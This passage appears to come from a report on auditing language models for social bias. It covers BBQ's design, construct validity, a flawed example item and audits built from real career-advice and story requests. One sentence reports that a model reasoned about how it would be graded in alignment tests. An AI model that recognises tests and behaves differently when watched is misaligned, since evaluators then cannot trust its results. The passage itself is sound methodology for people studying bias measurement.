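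Parrish, Chen and colleagues (2021), who created BBQ, defend its artificial design. They based each question on a documented stereotype and always included a correct answer, so that they could see when a model's bias overrides that answer. This gives good reason to treat a failure as evidence of bias, since a model that blames the grandfather after reading that the grandson was at fault has let a stereotype outweigh the evidence. A pass is weaker evidence of fairness, because a model can answer such questions perfectly and still give women and men different career advice.

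*Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of LLM benchmarks, describes several ways to check whether a test measures the intended quality, a property psychologists call construct validity. One is to check whether the questions cover all the important parts of that quality, which is called content validity. BBQ, for example, covers stereotyped inferences about people in a text, but not condescension towards the user. Another is to check whether scores correlate with other tests of the same quality and not with tests of different ones. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) expresses this check statistically. If models' BBQ accuracy correlated 0.8 with their reading comprehension and 0.2 with their rate of stereotyping in real chats, the benchmark would mostly be measuring reading comprehension.

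Developers also need to check individual questions. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) prints a BBQ example in which a 72-year-old and a grandson are choosing seats at a concert, and the question is who was hearing impaired. The desired answer is listed as the grandson, but nothing in the printed text supports it. The example is probably missing the sentence that identifies him. If the data contained the same error, a model would lose a mark for correctly answering that there was not enough information.

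### Building an audit from actual use

Employment testing offers a remedy for much of this, beginning with the definition. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, divide measurement into four levels. For career advice, they might look like this:

- **Background concept:** the assistant should not hold anyone back because of their gender.
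- **Systematized concept:** the assistant recommends lower-paid occupations to women than to men who state the same experience, aims and constraints.
- **Measurement instrument:** 500 real requests for career advice, each with 20 names, and a rule for looking up the typical pay of every occupation recommended.
- **Measurements:** the pay figure for each answer.

Wallach and her co-authors observe that machine-learning researchers tend to go straight from the background concept to the instrument. Disagreements about fairness then turn into disagreements about scores. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) add in *Position*, a later version of the argument, that spelling out the concept lets people without technical training take part in the debate. A careers adviser who doesn't know how the model works could still object that the definition above ignores job security.

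The auditor then needs tasks that represent what people ask, just as a job analysis identifies what workers do. Eloundou and colleagues came close to this by sorting about 11.4 million real messages into tasks, although 70% of the messages fitted none of their categories. The tasks also differ in importance. Suppose stories make up 10% of requests and have a stereotyping rate of 1%, while career advice makes up 2% and has a rate of 0.5%. Stories then produce ten times as many stereotyped answers as career advice, but one stereotyped piece of career advice may do more harm than ten stereotyped stories. The auditor should report results for each task separately or explain how the tasks are weighted.

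Another advantage of requests from real use is that a model is less likely to recognise them as a test. OpenAI found that in alignment tests GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes reasoned about how it would be graded, but it very rarely did so in simulations of ordinary use.

Auditors need more than one design to compare similar requests across groups. They can send the same message under different names to isolate the effect of the name, or translate it into different dialects to isolate the effect of dialect. To capture differences in what people ask about, they can instead match real requests from different groups by task and difficulty, much as in DIF analysis. As in DIF analysis, the measure used for matching can itself be biased. If the model or person judging difficulty underrates requests written in one dialect, the comparison will hide some of the bias.

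The auditor must also assign the identity to the user rather than to the model. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) distinguishes between telling a model that it is a Black physician and telling it that it is the assistant of one. Only the second instruction resembles a chatbot's situation when its user is Black.

Finally, the auditor should check whether the scores predict harm. One way is to score many model versions on the benchmark and test whether those with worse scores also give more stereotyped or condescending answers in a sample of real chats, as judged by raters from the affected groups. A more direct study would follow users. For example, a careers service could randomly assign consenting job seekers to two versions of an assistant, one of which scores worse on the audit, and record which jobs they apply for and what salaries they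 request. If women who used the worse-scoring version applied for lower-paid jobs than women who used the other, and men's applications did not differ between the two versions, the audit score would have predicted a real disadvantage.
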